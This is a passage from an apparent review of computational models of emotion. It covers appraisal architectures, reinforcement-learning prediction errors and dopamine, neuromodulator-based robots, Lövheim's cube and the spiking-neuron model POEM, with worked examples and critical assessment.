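These percentages somewhat overstate how well the winning formula works. The researchers adjusted up to four constants in each formula to fit the data, and the data were averages for four groups of players, which hide differences between individuals. They also tested only a simplified version of the Soar formula. Surprise-based formulas have done well in other experiments, where people learn the result of a gamble all at once, so each kind of formula may suit a different kind of situation.

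The results for joy do not quite fit EMA either. EMA produces joy only when success is certain, but in the best formula joy grows as winning becomes more likely. The researchers suggest that players may have felt a little joy each time they sank a ship, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it.

### Psi and MicroPsi

EMA computes an emotion and then uses it to direct the rest of the program. In his Psi theory, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner instead describes an emotion as a particular configuration of settings that affect the whole mind. Joschka Bach developed the theory into an architecture called MicroPsi, which represents emotions the same way.

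A Psi agent has physical needs such as energy, social needs such as company, and cognitive needs such as certainty and competence. Unmet needs create urges, which help to adjust the agent's settings for arousal, resolution level and selection threshold. Arousal is how ready the agent is to act. Resolution level, or depth of processing, is how much detail it takes into account when it perceives and plans. The selection threshold is how much stronger a rival motive must be before the agent switches to it.

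Suppose the robot is delivering a parcel with a motive of strength 6, and its motive to recharge reaches 7. With a selection threshold of 0, it goes to recharge. With a threshold of 2, recharging would need a strength above 8, so the robot continues the delivery. If an obstacle then raises its arousal and its threshold and makes its processing shallower, the robot pushes ahead, overlooks detours and is hard to distract, much like an angry person. A frightened robot might combine high arousal with a low threshold, so that it keeps interrupting its task to check for danger.

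The theory explains how one emotion can have many effects at once, because a few settings affect perception, planning and action together. But the settings alone cannot distinguish emotions such as guilt and shame, which may be equally arousing and differ mainly in what they are about. To tell them apart, the agent also has to represent what it has done and who might object.

### Who does the appraising?

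An engineer can open any of these programs and see why the robot is afraid. In EMA, a fear of 5 might come from a 50% chance of losing something worth 10. Definite rules also make errors easier to find. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* uses a standard clinical questionnaire about emotion and coping to compare EMA's responses with people's, and reports that the model "did quite well". Marsella and Gratch later changed their rule for anger to include control, partly because of evaluations like this.

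The link to neurons is much weaker. Marinier and colleagues include no neurological model, and EMA does not explicitly model the body's response. EMA multiplies value by probability, and Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza applied a similar calculation to their monkey recordings, but they did not show that the brain performs it.

EMA's fear also ends too abruptly. When the corridor clears, the program deletes the threat and the fear disappears with it, whereas a mouse's aggressive state takes tens of seconds to decay after an intruder leaves. Mood lasts longer only if other appraisals sustain it, and EMA has no rule for how slowly fear should fade.

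Another weakness is that much of the apparent intelligence comes from the designer. Marsella and Gratch specified for EMA that injury was bad and that an umbrella could stop a pigeon. Proponents can reply that any planning program needs such facts about its particular situation, while the appraisal rules stay the same across situations. *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems* goes further and treats appraisal theory as a list of requirements for building a mind, since any mind has to judge whether events are threats or opportunities and organise a response.

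This reply works only if the details of a situation can be ignored once an agent has appraised it. *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* makes that assumption testable by predicting that situations with the same appraisals should produce the same emotions. It also mentions a reason for doubt: describing the same choice differently can change how people respond. Even if the prediction holds, the rules do not explain why the robot should value the delivery at 10.

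Large language models can now supply some of the missing judgements. Given a written description of the corridor, a model can identify a trolley as easy to move and a locked fire door as hard to move, without a specific rule for either. In 2024, Maximilian Croissant and colleagues described game characters whose language model appraises what has happened before writing their reply. A designer could also feed a model's ratings into formulas like EMA's.

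This saves the designer work but makes the robot harder to inspect. The engineer could still see that the model had rated the danger at 50%, but not exactly why. A small change in the description might also change the rating. A sensible rating would show that the model had a useful concept of fear, as S.M. does, but not that the robot was afraid.

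## Can reward signals serve as emotions in learning agents?

Some researchers argue that the signal driving reinforcement learning functions as an emotion. The designer of a rule-based robot sets the value of a delivery directly, for example at 10. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies only rewards, and the program, or agent, learns how good everything else is. The agent observes its situation (its state), chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones. Over many attempts, it learns a value for each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. If only a completed delivery earns a reward, a delivery robot first learns a high value for the customer's doorstep, then for the corridor leading there, and eventually for the lift leading to the corridor.

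### The temporal-difference error

That signal is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state the agent has just left, V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached, and r is any reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

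Suppose the robot leaves a state with a value of 2, opens a door and finds a short cut with a value of 5. It has not delivered anything yet, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 2 = 2.5. The robot then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate, V(s). If that fraction is 0.1, V(s) rises from 2 to 2.25, and the next time the robot opens the door the error is 2.25. Once V(s) reaches 4.5, the short cut is no longer a surprise and the error is zero.

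### Dopamine as a prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this error with the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due.

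The equation produces the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the errors are:

| Event | r | V(s) | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light that predicts juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Later experiments strengthened the comparison. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the calculated error from one step to the next.

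In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) recorded from single dopamine neurons in mice and found that they differ systematically in how they respond to surprises. Schultz and colleagues had thought that different dopamine neurons responded in much the same way. Optimistic neurons respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and pessimistic neurons do the opposite. Suppose a cue leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and to nothing otherwise. A neuron that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on a prediction of 5 drops. One that weights good surprises three times as heavily settles on 7.5, and one that weights bad surprises three times as heavily settles on 2.5. If the cue always led to 5 drops, all three would settle on 5. Together, the neurons represent the range of possible rewards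 as well as the average. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex.

Other researchers dispute whether dopamine works by prediction error at all. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so the total they learned in a given time did not depend on the number of cue-reward pairings. Under the standard account, more pairings in the same time should produce more learning. The results favour a retrospective account, in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for its cause.

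The two sides also disagree about how extra rewards weaken a learned link between a cue and a reward. Qian and colleagues found that rewards without a cue weaken the link more than rewards that follow another cue, and took this as support for the prediction-error account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* counters that animals may treat the two cues as partly equivalent, in which case the retrospective account predicts the same result. A machine can learn from temporal-difference errors in either case, but the claim that animal emotions are such errors depends more on which side is right.

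### Joy, distress, hope and fear

*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) argues that emotions are temporal difference errors, which are errors in an agent's predictions of reward. In this theory, joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that an agent anticipates when it imagines a possible future, so they require a model of what might happen next. Disappointment is a negative error that corrects an earlier hope, and Broekens gives the example of a lottery player whose numbers all match except the last.

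Broekens identifies emotion with the error rather than with reward or value because emotions depend on where a person started. Someone who had nothing and wins half a million ends up with the same amount as someone who had a million and loses half, but they feel opposite emotions. The error also explains why joy fades. A person who gets a warm reply every time they give flowers comes to expect it, so the reply brings less joy, and they are distressed when it doesn't come, like the monkey whose juice fails to arrive.

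*Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker, 2014) describes an early version of the model, which treated the value of the current state as hope if it was positive and fear if it was negative, so the agent could not have both at once. In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker instead have the agent simulate many possible futures and multiply the probability of each by the error it would produce. The largest positive result is the agent's hope, and the largest negative one is its fear.

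Suppose the delivery robot is near a staircase and faces three possible futures. The value of its current state is their average, (0.6 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × −20) = 4. Ignoring discounting, its anticipated errors are:

| Possible future | Probability | Value | Error | Probability × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers on time | 0.6 | 10 | +6 | +3.6 |
| Arrives too late | 0.3 | 0 | −4 | −1.2 |
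| Falls down the stairs | 0.1 | −20 | −24 | −2.4 |

The robot has a hope of 3.6 and a fear of 2.4, and it can report that the fear is about the stairs. The early version would have given it a hope of 4 and no fear.

### What the simulations reproduced

Jacobs and colleagues simulated an agent that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy weakened when the same reward kept coming, fear faded when the feared outcome stopped happening, and more random results made joy and distress more intense. The researchers could not confirm another prediction, that lower expectations reduce hope and intensify joy or distress.

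Moerland and colleagues tested their version in three simple games. In one, a taxi had to deliver a passenger, and 30% of drop-offs failed. The taxi had no hope after its first success because it had not yet encountered a failure and so predicted that it would always succeed. Hope appeared only after a drop-off failed. In another game, an agent's fear rose as it walked closer to a cliff with slippery ground along the edge. In a version of Pac-Man, hope was strongest just before corners, where a ghost might be waiting, and weak right beside the prize, because the agent already predicted that it would almost certainly get it.

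These patterns make the labels plausible, but the researchers chose the games and compared the results with general findings from psychology, not with people's ratings in the same situations. Broekens accepts that researchers still need to reproduce data on the intensity of human emotions. The theory also makes at least one doubtful prediction. If the robot were certain to fall down the stairs, its current value would already be −20, so the anticipated error would be zero and it would have no fear, but people often dread a painful operation they know is coming.

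### Mood as a running average

An error lasts for only one step, whereas a mood can last for days. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood tracks whether recent outcomes have tended to be better or worse than expected. Two equations capture the idea in a simple form:

new mood = m + η(δ − m)

perceived reward = r + fm

Here m is the current mood, η sets how quickly it changes and f sets how strongly it affects the perceived value of new rewards. The first equation is a leaky integrator of prediction errors. With η = 0.1, five errors of +2 in a row raise the mood from 0 to about 0.8. If f = 1, a reward of 10 now counts as 10.8. After ten more steps with no prediction errors, the mood falls to about 0.3.

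Eldar and colleagues argue that this bias can speed up learning. After good rain, an animal finds more fruit than expected on one tree after another. Its mood improves, each new fruit seems better than it is, and the animal raises its expectations for the other trees faster than it would by judging each one separately. But if the bias is too strong, a bad mood can make outcomes seem so much worse that the resulting negative errors worsen the mood further.

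They also describe an experiment in which people played slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw that won or lost them $7. Among people who reported unstable emotions (28 in each group), winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw, and losers preferred those they had played before it. The machines paid out at similar rates, so the mood caused by the draw had changed what people learned about the machines.

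### Measuring happiness during gambling

Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested the link between prediction errors and momentary happiness by having people gamble and repeatedly rate how happy they were. In a version of the task described in *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder*, people made 150 choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, and rated their happiness from 1 to 100 after every two or three choices. The equation that Rutledge's group fitted to such ratings, as *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives it, is

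Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁Σλ^(t−j)CRⱼ + w₂Σλ^(t−j)EVⱼ + w₃Σλ^(t−j)RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is a sure amount the person chose, EV is the average payout of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the gamble's result minus that average. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline happiness, the other weights set how much each term matters, and λ is the fraction of an event's effect that remains after each trial. A 50/50 gamble between 10 and 0 has an EV of 5, so winning gives an RPE of +5 and losing gives −5. If λ = 0.7, about a third of the effect remains three trials later.

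People's happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had earned in total. Eldar and colleagues report the same result in a smartphone version with 18,420 participants. *A link between age, affect, and predictions* reports that a drug that boosts dopamine amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness, so dopamine may contribute directly.

In two experiments described in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a person's reward on the current trial explained only part of the variation in how happy they said they were, 16% in one and 20% in the other. The full equation also uses expectations and earlier trials, so it should fit better.

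It is also unclear which prediction error matters. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it. Participants' happiness followed the error in their estimates of that chance. If someone thought they had a 30% chance of winning and won, this error would be 0.7 whether the prize was 10 or 100, while the reward prediction error would be 7 or 70. The finding supports a link between happiness and learning but counts against treating joy as the reward prediction error.

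Any theory that bases emotion on prediction errors also has difficulty with constant hardship. An agent that receives −1 at every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, learns that its state is worth −10. Its error is then −1 + (0.9 × −10) + 10 = 0, which implies no distress and, on Eldar and colleagues' account, a neutral mood. Broekens tentatively suggests that mood is instead the value of the current state, which would make this agent's mood very low.

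### Showing people that a robot is learning

A running average of errors might also help people who teach robots. People often assume that a robot that keeps failing isn't learning, even when its internal values are changing quickly. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, found this mistake in an existing collection of 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents. To correct it, they designed a signal called Insight, modelled on the human "Aha!" moment. Insight is the average size of the last five temporal-difference errors, ignoring their signs. For example, errors of 0, 0, 2.5, 0 and −1 give an Insight of 0.7.

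The signal, called Insight, was tested on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 64 squares. The robot earned 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. It made 300 attempts in each of five runs. Insight peaked sharply during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly improved. Over later attempts, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start as the robot learned the value of earlier squares. Smaller peaks continued after the robot's behaviour had settled, so the signal showed learning that an observer could not see from behaviour alone.

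Vases produced by far the highest average Insight. The researchers compare this to trauma, though not literally. The average is high largely because the robot learned to avoid vases, so it hit them too rarely to get used to them. It visited the exit hundreds of times, which brought the exit's average down.

The researchers did not show the signal to any people, so it is unknown whether it would help them teach the robot. Insight also ignores the sign of the error, so it resembles salience more than valence. A teacher who saw a peak would know that the robot had encountered something unexpected, but not whether it was good or bad.

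### Is the error an emotion?

A thermostat also computes an error, the gap between the room's temperature and its target, but Broekens's theory excludes it because it does not learn. For animals, Broekens's criterion for having emotions is the ability to learn from delayed rewards and punishments. A short program that learns to cross a grid can do this too, but Broekens holds that such programs simulate emotions without having them, just as a weather simulation does not produce rain.

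That answers a question about feeling, but not whether the error functions as an emotional state. Of Anderson and Adolphs's four properties, the error has valence and scalability, but it disappears after one step and directly corrects only the estimate for what the agent has just done. The running average persists and affects how the agent learns from unrelated rewards, so an agent with this kind of mood is closer to having an emotional state than one with errors alone. By contrast, Broekens's definition excludes mood. It also classes rage as a "proto-emotion", partly because rage lasts too long, although the long-lasting aggressive state in mice is one of the best-studied emotional states in neuroscience.

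A single number also cannot separate fear from anger. Broekens replies that the error supplies only the valence and intensity, and that the agent's other knowledge, such as who caused the harm, determines which emotion it is. He concedes that standard reinforcement learning cannot represent blame. Dopamine neurons may carry more than a single number. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, report that groups of these neurons signal what was unexpected as well as how good it was. But this signal doesn't identify who was to blame, so a learning agent would still need something like EMA's appraisals to become angry.

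The last objection is that the reward comes from outside the agent, so the agent's fears depend on numbers that someone else chose. Moerland and colleagues, for example, made the penalty for falling off the cliff 1,000 times as large as the penalty for taking a step. In earlier versions with a smaller ratio, the agent sometimes feared a step backwards more than the cliff, because the step was much more likely.

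One reply is that animals did not choose their rewards either, since evolution made sugar pleasant and injury painful. Another is that an agent can generate some of its own rewards, as Marinier and Laird's maze agents did, though a designer still wrote the rule for generating them. Broekens accepts that reward needs a biological basis in physiology and the drive to survive. An animal that ignores pain or hunger may die, whereas the cleaning robot only loses points when it breaks a vase. Some designers therefore base a robot's rewards on needs it must meet to keep running, such as energy.

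## Can emotion be modelled with simulated neurons and neuromodulators?

The prediction error that drives a learning agent resembles one brain signal, the firing of dopamine neurons. Some designers follow the brain more closely by simulating several neuromodulators at once or by building networks of spiking neurons. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how groups of neurons respond or learn. The neurons that make them are in a few areas deep in the brain, but their fibres spread across the cortex, so a small group of cells can affect perception, memory and action at the same time.

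### Emotions as neuromodulation

In *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions* (2004), the computational neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous argues that emotions arise from neuromodulation and not from dedicated emotion centres. Every brain area that contributes to fear also has non-emotional functions, so a surgeon could not remove fear without impairing other functions.

In his account, a main function of emotion is to send simple messages that have large effects. When the woman screams at the charging dog, the scream and the rush of adrenaline carry little information about what is wrong, but both change what happens next. Noradrenaline works similarly inside the brain. Its widespread release makes neurons easier to excite, so one region can drive another without precisely timing its own firing.

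A delivery robot could use the same principle. One part of the program would broadcast "danger: 0.8", and every other part would respond in its own way. The camera would take more pictures, the planner would consider only the next few seconds, and the motors would slow down. The designer has to choose a small set of such messages and build parts that use them well. Fellous notes that robots with different tasks might need very different sets of messages, some quite unlike human emotions.

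The mouse experiments partly support him. Disrupting the receptors for two neuropeptides abolished the lasting aggressive signal, as his account would predict. But those receptors were in one group of neurons that makes a mouse attack when switched on, so where a chemical acts matters as much as its amount. A broadcast chemical signal, like a prediction error, also doesn't identify who is to blame.

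Fellous returned to the idea in a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop. He argues that AI systems learn and decide without any sense of the value of objects and actions, and that artificial emotions built from simulated neuromodulation could provide that sense. He expects such systems to learn more efficiently, adapt faster, seek out knowledge without being prompted and interact better with people. He presents this as a research agenda and gives no experimental evidence for these benefits.

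### Doya's four settings

A broadcast signal needs something to adjust. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators correspond to four quantities in reinforcement learning:

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error (δ) | The agent raises its estimate of what it has just done |
| Serotonin | Discount factor (γ) | Distant rewards count for more |
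| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature (β) | Choices are less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate (α) | New experience counts for more |

The discount factor, γ, sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5 now if γ = 0.9, but only about 0.01 if γ = 0.5, so the agent will make little effort to get it. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the past the agent averages over. With α = 0.1, its estimates reflect roughly the last ten outcomes.

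Inverse temperature appears in a common rule for choosing between actions:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is its estimated value, and the sum runs over all available actions. Suppose a robot can take a corridor worth 1 or a corridor worth 0. The probability of taking the better one is then e^β/(e^β + 1). At β = 0 the robot picks at random. At β = 1 it takes the better corridor 73% of the time, and at β = 5, 99% of the time. A low β is useful while the robot's estimates are still poor, because the robot keeps trying corridors that may be better than estimated.

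Doya's scheme is about learning, but a designer could build something like an emotion by changing several of its settings together. After a loud crash, a robot might lower γ, raise β and raise α. It would then give weight mainly to the next few seconds, take the escape it rated best and learn a lot from the result. Psi agents use a few global settings in much the same way.

*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from Doya's institute in Okinawa (OIST), reviews later experiments that support parts of the scheme. The dopamine part has the most support, despite the dispute over prediction errors. Serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for delayed food or water, and several laboratories found that activating these neurons made animals more willing to wait. However, serotonin also seems to help animals switch choices when the rewards change, and one model links it to the learning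 rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.

Acetylcholine helps animals learn from new sensory input, as Doya's scheme predicts. The evidence on noradrenaline is mixed. Researchers have linked brief bursts of activity in noradrenaline neurons to choosing the best response, which fits a higher β, but sustained activity to exploration, which implies a lower one. In a rival theory by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan, both chemicals signal uncertainty. Acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, as when an agent knows that a lift breaks down on three days in ten, and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, as when the lift turns out to have been removed.

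Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, instead proposed that serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review, reports recent evidence that the two do act as opposed but complementary signals in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. Serotonin could play both roles, but then a model couldn't represent it with a single number.

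Software designers can choose whichever interpretation they like. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with four numbers named after the same chemicals. In this system, noradrenaline sets the learning rate, dopamine sets exploration, serotonin sets how patiently the system consolidates memories, and acetylcholine sets how much attention goes to new information. When an event raises one of these numbers, the increase halves every five minutes. The system would work the same way if its designers swapped the names, so its performance could not show which interpretation of the brain is correct.

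### Krichmar's anxious and curious robot

In *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, Krichmar (2013) gave simulated neuromodulators to a real robot, a wheeled iRobot Create with a laser range finder and a small laptop. He tested it much as researchers test anxiety in rodents, which tend to stay near the nest and the walls of a new enclosure before entering the middle. The robot spent four minutes in a dark arena with a docking station in one corner and an object in the centre. About halfway through, Krichmar turned the lights on for ten seconds.

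The robot had two anxious behaviours, following the wall and looking for its dock, and two curious ones, crossing open space and approaching an object. Its small network contained one dopamine neuron and one serotonin neuron. Detecting an object excited the dopamine neuron, bright light excited the serotonin neuron, and a bump excited both. The serotonin neuron also inhibited the dopamine neuron. Three other neurons, which together represented acetylcholine and noradrenaline, filtered out events that kept repeating, so the robot learned to ignore constant bumps.

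Each chemical also had a background level that outlasted the event. A noticeable event multiplied this level by 1.25. Otherwise, about once a second, the level moved back towards 1:

new level = old level + (1 − old level)/τ

This is a leaky integrator, and the time constant τ stands for how slowly neurons clear the chemical away. If serotonin has risen to 2, then 100 seconds later about 13% of the increase remains with τ = 50, and about 51% with τ = 150. With τ = 1, the increase is gone after a single step. Krichmar changed the time constants and ran each version five times:

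| Serotonin τ | Dopamine τ | Behaviour after the flash |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Anxious for about 50 seconds; curious more than half the time by 100 seconds |
| 150 | 50 | Anxious for the rest of the trial |
| 1 | 50 | Briefly anxious, then more curious than in the first version |
| 50 | 150 | Still anxious at first, but more curious overall |
| 50 | 1 | Much more anxious overall |

Normally, the network's frontal neurons quieted the serotonin neuron once the robot had begun to respond. When he cut that connection, the robot stayed anxious until the end of every trial. Cutting the matching connection to the dopamine neuron made the robot more exploratory but did not eliminate its anxiety, probably because serotonin could still suppress dopamine.

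The robot's state comes fairly close to having the four properties that Anderson and Adolphs look for. It is graded, it outlasts the flash, and it favours either approach or withdrawal. It also affects how the robot responds to other events, since a bump is more likely to send the robot home when serotonin is high.

The experiment is weaker as evidence about serotonin in animals. Krichmar designed the robot so that light raised serotonin and serotonin produced withdrawal, so long-lasting serotonin was bound to make it withdrawn. His comparisons with rodents are qualitative, and one result conflicts with the rat data. Lowering serotonin through diet made rats more anxious in this kind of test, but lowering it in the robot made the robot bolder. Krichmar suggests that the diet lowers serotonin only moderately in rats, and that a moderate change to the robot might resolve the difference, but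 he did not try one.

### Lövheim's cube and NEUCOGAR

Krichmar's two chemicals produce only anxiety and curiosity. In 2012 the Swedish researcher Hugo Lövheim proposed that three chemicals from the monoamine family (serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline) produce eight emotions. His model is a cube with one axis for each chemical. Each corner represents a combination of high or low levels, and Lövheim matched the corners to eight basic emotions listed by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. Fear, for example, combines high dopamine with low serotonin and low noradrenaline, while anger has the same levels of dopamine and serotonin but high noradrenaline.

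The evidence for this is weak. Three quantities that are each high or low always give eight combinations, and eight emotions can be assigned to them in 40,320 ways, so the matching number is not evidence for the model. The position of fear is also odd, because researchers usually associate noradrenaline with stress and the fight-or-flight response. *Monoamine Neurotransmitters Control Basic Emotions and Affect Major Depressive Disorders* calls the effects of monoamines on emotion "quite mixed", and points out that doctors use drugs that act on all three for almost every psychological disorder. It proposes instead that dopamine is linked to joy, and groups fear and anger together as stress. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* objects that the cube has no obvious place for love, which is not simply a kind of joy.

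A cube of this kind also gives each chemical one level for the whole brain. A neuromodulator's effect depends on which receptors it binds to, so the same amount of serotonin can have different effects in different parts of the brain.

The NEUCOGAR project nevertheless started from the cube. *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* (Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues, 2016) maps the cube's axes onto the workings of an ordinary computer. In this mapping, dopamine makes the processors busier and increases the amount of stored data. Serotonin also makes the processors busier, and adds connections between parts of the system. Noradrenaline concentrates processing power and memory on the current task, as attention does.

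To test the mapping, Vallverdú and colleagues simulated one second of activity in a brain pathway that helps control movement. They released dopamine at 400 milliseconds, and the simulated thalamus and motor cortex fired more until about 550 milliseconds. They treat the extra firing as extra computing and conclude that the result confirms their approach for the dopamine axis.

The simulation confirms much less than that. They built it on the standard account of this pathway, in which dopamine releases the thalamus from inhibition, so more firing was expected whatever role dopamine plays in emotion. They describe the experiment as modelling fear, but the simulation contained no threat, no choice and no behaviour that fear could change. They did not test serotonin or noradrenaline.

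### The semantic pointer theory

The cube reduces an emotion to three levels. *The semantic pointer theory of emotion* (Kajić, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) instead addresses how a brain could combine a pounding heart, a judgement of danger and the idea of a dog into a single state. It proposes that an emotion is a semantic pointer, a pattern of firing that compresses several other patterns, which the brain can approximately recover from it.

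Their model, POEM, represents everything as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Suppose one neuron fires at 50 + 50x spikes per second and another at 50 − 50x, where x is a number between −1 and 1. When x is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30. Multiplying these rates by weights of 0.01 and −0.01, then adding the results, gives back 0.4. A larger group of neurons can represent a whole vector in the same way, with a separate set of weights for each number in the list. The software calculates these weights. It also calculates the connections that make one group of neurons compute a function of what another represents.

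Simply adding vectors would be a poor way to combine them. The sum of "mother", "shouts at" and "child" is the same whoever is shouting. POEM therefore binds vectors with an operation called circular convolution. For two vectors a and b with n numbers each, numbered from 0, entry k of the result is

cₖ = Σ aⱼb₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎

where j runs from 0 to n − 1 and positions wrap around at the end of the list. Binding (1, 2, 3) with (0, 1, 0), for instance, moves every number one place along and gives (3, 1, 2). Binding that result with (0, 0, 1) moves the numbers back and recovers (1, 2, 3). With the long random vectors that POEM uses, the result resembles neither input, and undoing the binding gives only an approximate copy, which the network then has to match to the nearest vector it knows.

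The model can now bind "mother" to "subject", "shouts at" to "action" and "child" to "object", and add the three results. The sum is one vector of the original length that still records who did what. On this theory, the woman's brain builds her fear of the dog in the same way. It binds the sight of the dog to its sound, her heartbeat to her breathing, and her judgement of danger to what her culture has taught her about dogs, and then binds the three results together.

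POEM has about 300,000 spiking neurons and a vocabulary of 55 concepts, each a random vector of 512 numbers. It rates a situation on three scales: how good or bad it is, how powerful, and how active. The ratings come from surveys and experiments with people. The model then picks the closest of 23 emotions. Kajić and colleagues ran six simulations:

| Input | Strongest emotions |
|---|---|
| Snake | Anxiety, fear, shame, stress |
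| Snake and glass, which together recall a zoo | Happiness, joy, love, pride, pleasure |
| Smile, then frown | Happiness, pleasure, contentment, love; then hate, irritation, anger |
| Faster heartbeat near an angry person, then near a euphoric one | Mainly anger; then happiness, joy, pleasure, contentment |
| Mother shouts at child | Mother: anger, hate, irritation. Child: anxiety, fear, shame, stress, with some love and happiness |
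| Taste of cake, then the thought of obesity | Contentment, happiness, pleasure; then love and sadness |

The fourth simulation imitates a 1962 experiment in which people injected with adrenaline tended to feel angry or euphoric depending on how someone else in the room behaved. Few other models cover bodily signals, reappraisal and the grammar of a sentence in one network.

The model's detailed results are less convincing. They include shame at seeing a snake and love on noticing that it is behind glass, which few people would feel. These results appear because shame is close to fear, and love close to joy, on the model's three scales. EMA would not produce this error, because its rule for guilt requires the agent to have caused the harm. The model also leaves out surprise, because the three scales do not capture it well.

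People supplied much of what the model appears to work out. Its rating for the snake was (−0.40, −0.50, 0.49), compared with (−0.39, −0.48, 0.47) in the human data it was given. The ratings for the shouting mother and her child came from an existing model of social interaction, so the neurons did not infer that people who shout are usually angry. The simulations also do not test the theory's most distinctive claim, which is about binding a bodily state to an appraisal. In the simulations where Kajić and colleagues describe binding, concepts are bound to grammatical roles or to other concepts.

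Kajić and colleagues acknowledge that POEM includes no neuromodulators and that producing an emotion label is not enough, because emotions should also affect action. POEM's fear response to the snake doesn't lead to any action. POEM is a better model of how a brain might represent emotion concepts than of an emotional state.

### Recent chips and networks

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work somewhat like spiking neurons, could run such models on very little power. Kajić and colleagues suggested using them to combine appraisal and bodily perception in a physical robot. Such chips controlled simple robots by 2019 and can now run more complex controllers. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran all the networks of a vision-based robot controller at once on Intel's Loihi 2 research chip, using milliwatts of power. An equivalent network controlled a simulated robot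 arm that inserted a plug, but nothing in the controller played the role of an emotion.

Engineers are also building neuromodulation into electronic circuits. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) presents an artificial neuron designed to switch between steady spiking and bursts, as some real neurons do in response to neuromodulators. This could let one circuit do several jobs without rewiring, but the work is about how the neuron fires, not emotion.

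The nearest thing to a recent test of emotional function uses ordinary software. *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification* (2026) adds an artificial affective state to a deep network and regulates that state to keep the network in good condition for learning. It builds on earlier methods in which quantities called anxiety and confidence alter how the network's connections change during training. The paper reports better classification, which shows that the adjustment is useful. But classifying images is a narrow test of anything called an emotion, because it gives the network nothing to approach, avoid or protect.

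Some neuromorphic engineers doubt that copying biology closely is worthwhile. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back", because conventional digital chips kept improving and were easier to design.

### What biological detail adds

Krichmar's robot would behave the same if he had called its two background levels "caution" and "curiosity". Its moods come from two fading numbers, one of which suppresses the other, and the feedback that reduces them. A short program could likewise look up the emotions nearest to a snake's ratings without simulating any neurons. POEM's neurons show that a brain could do this calculation, which matters to neuroscientists, but they do not give engineers a better answer.

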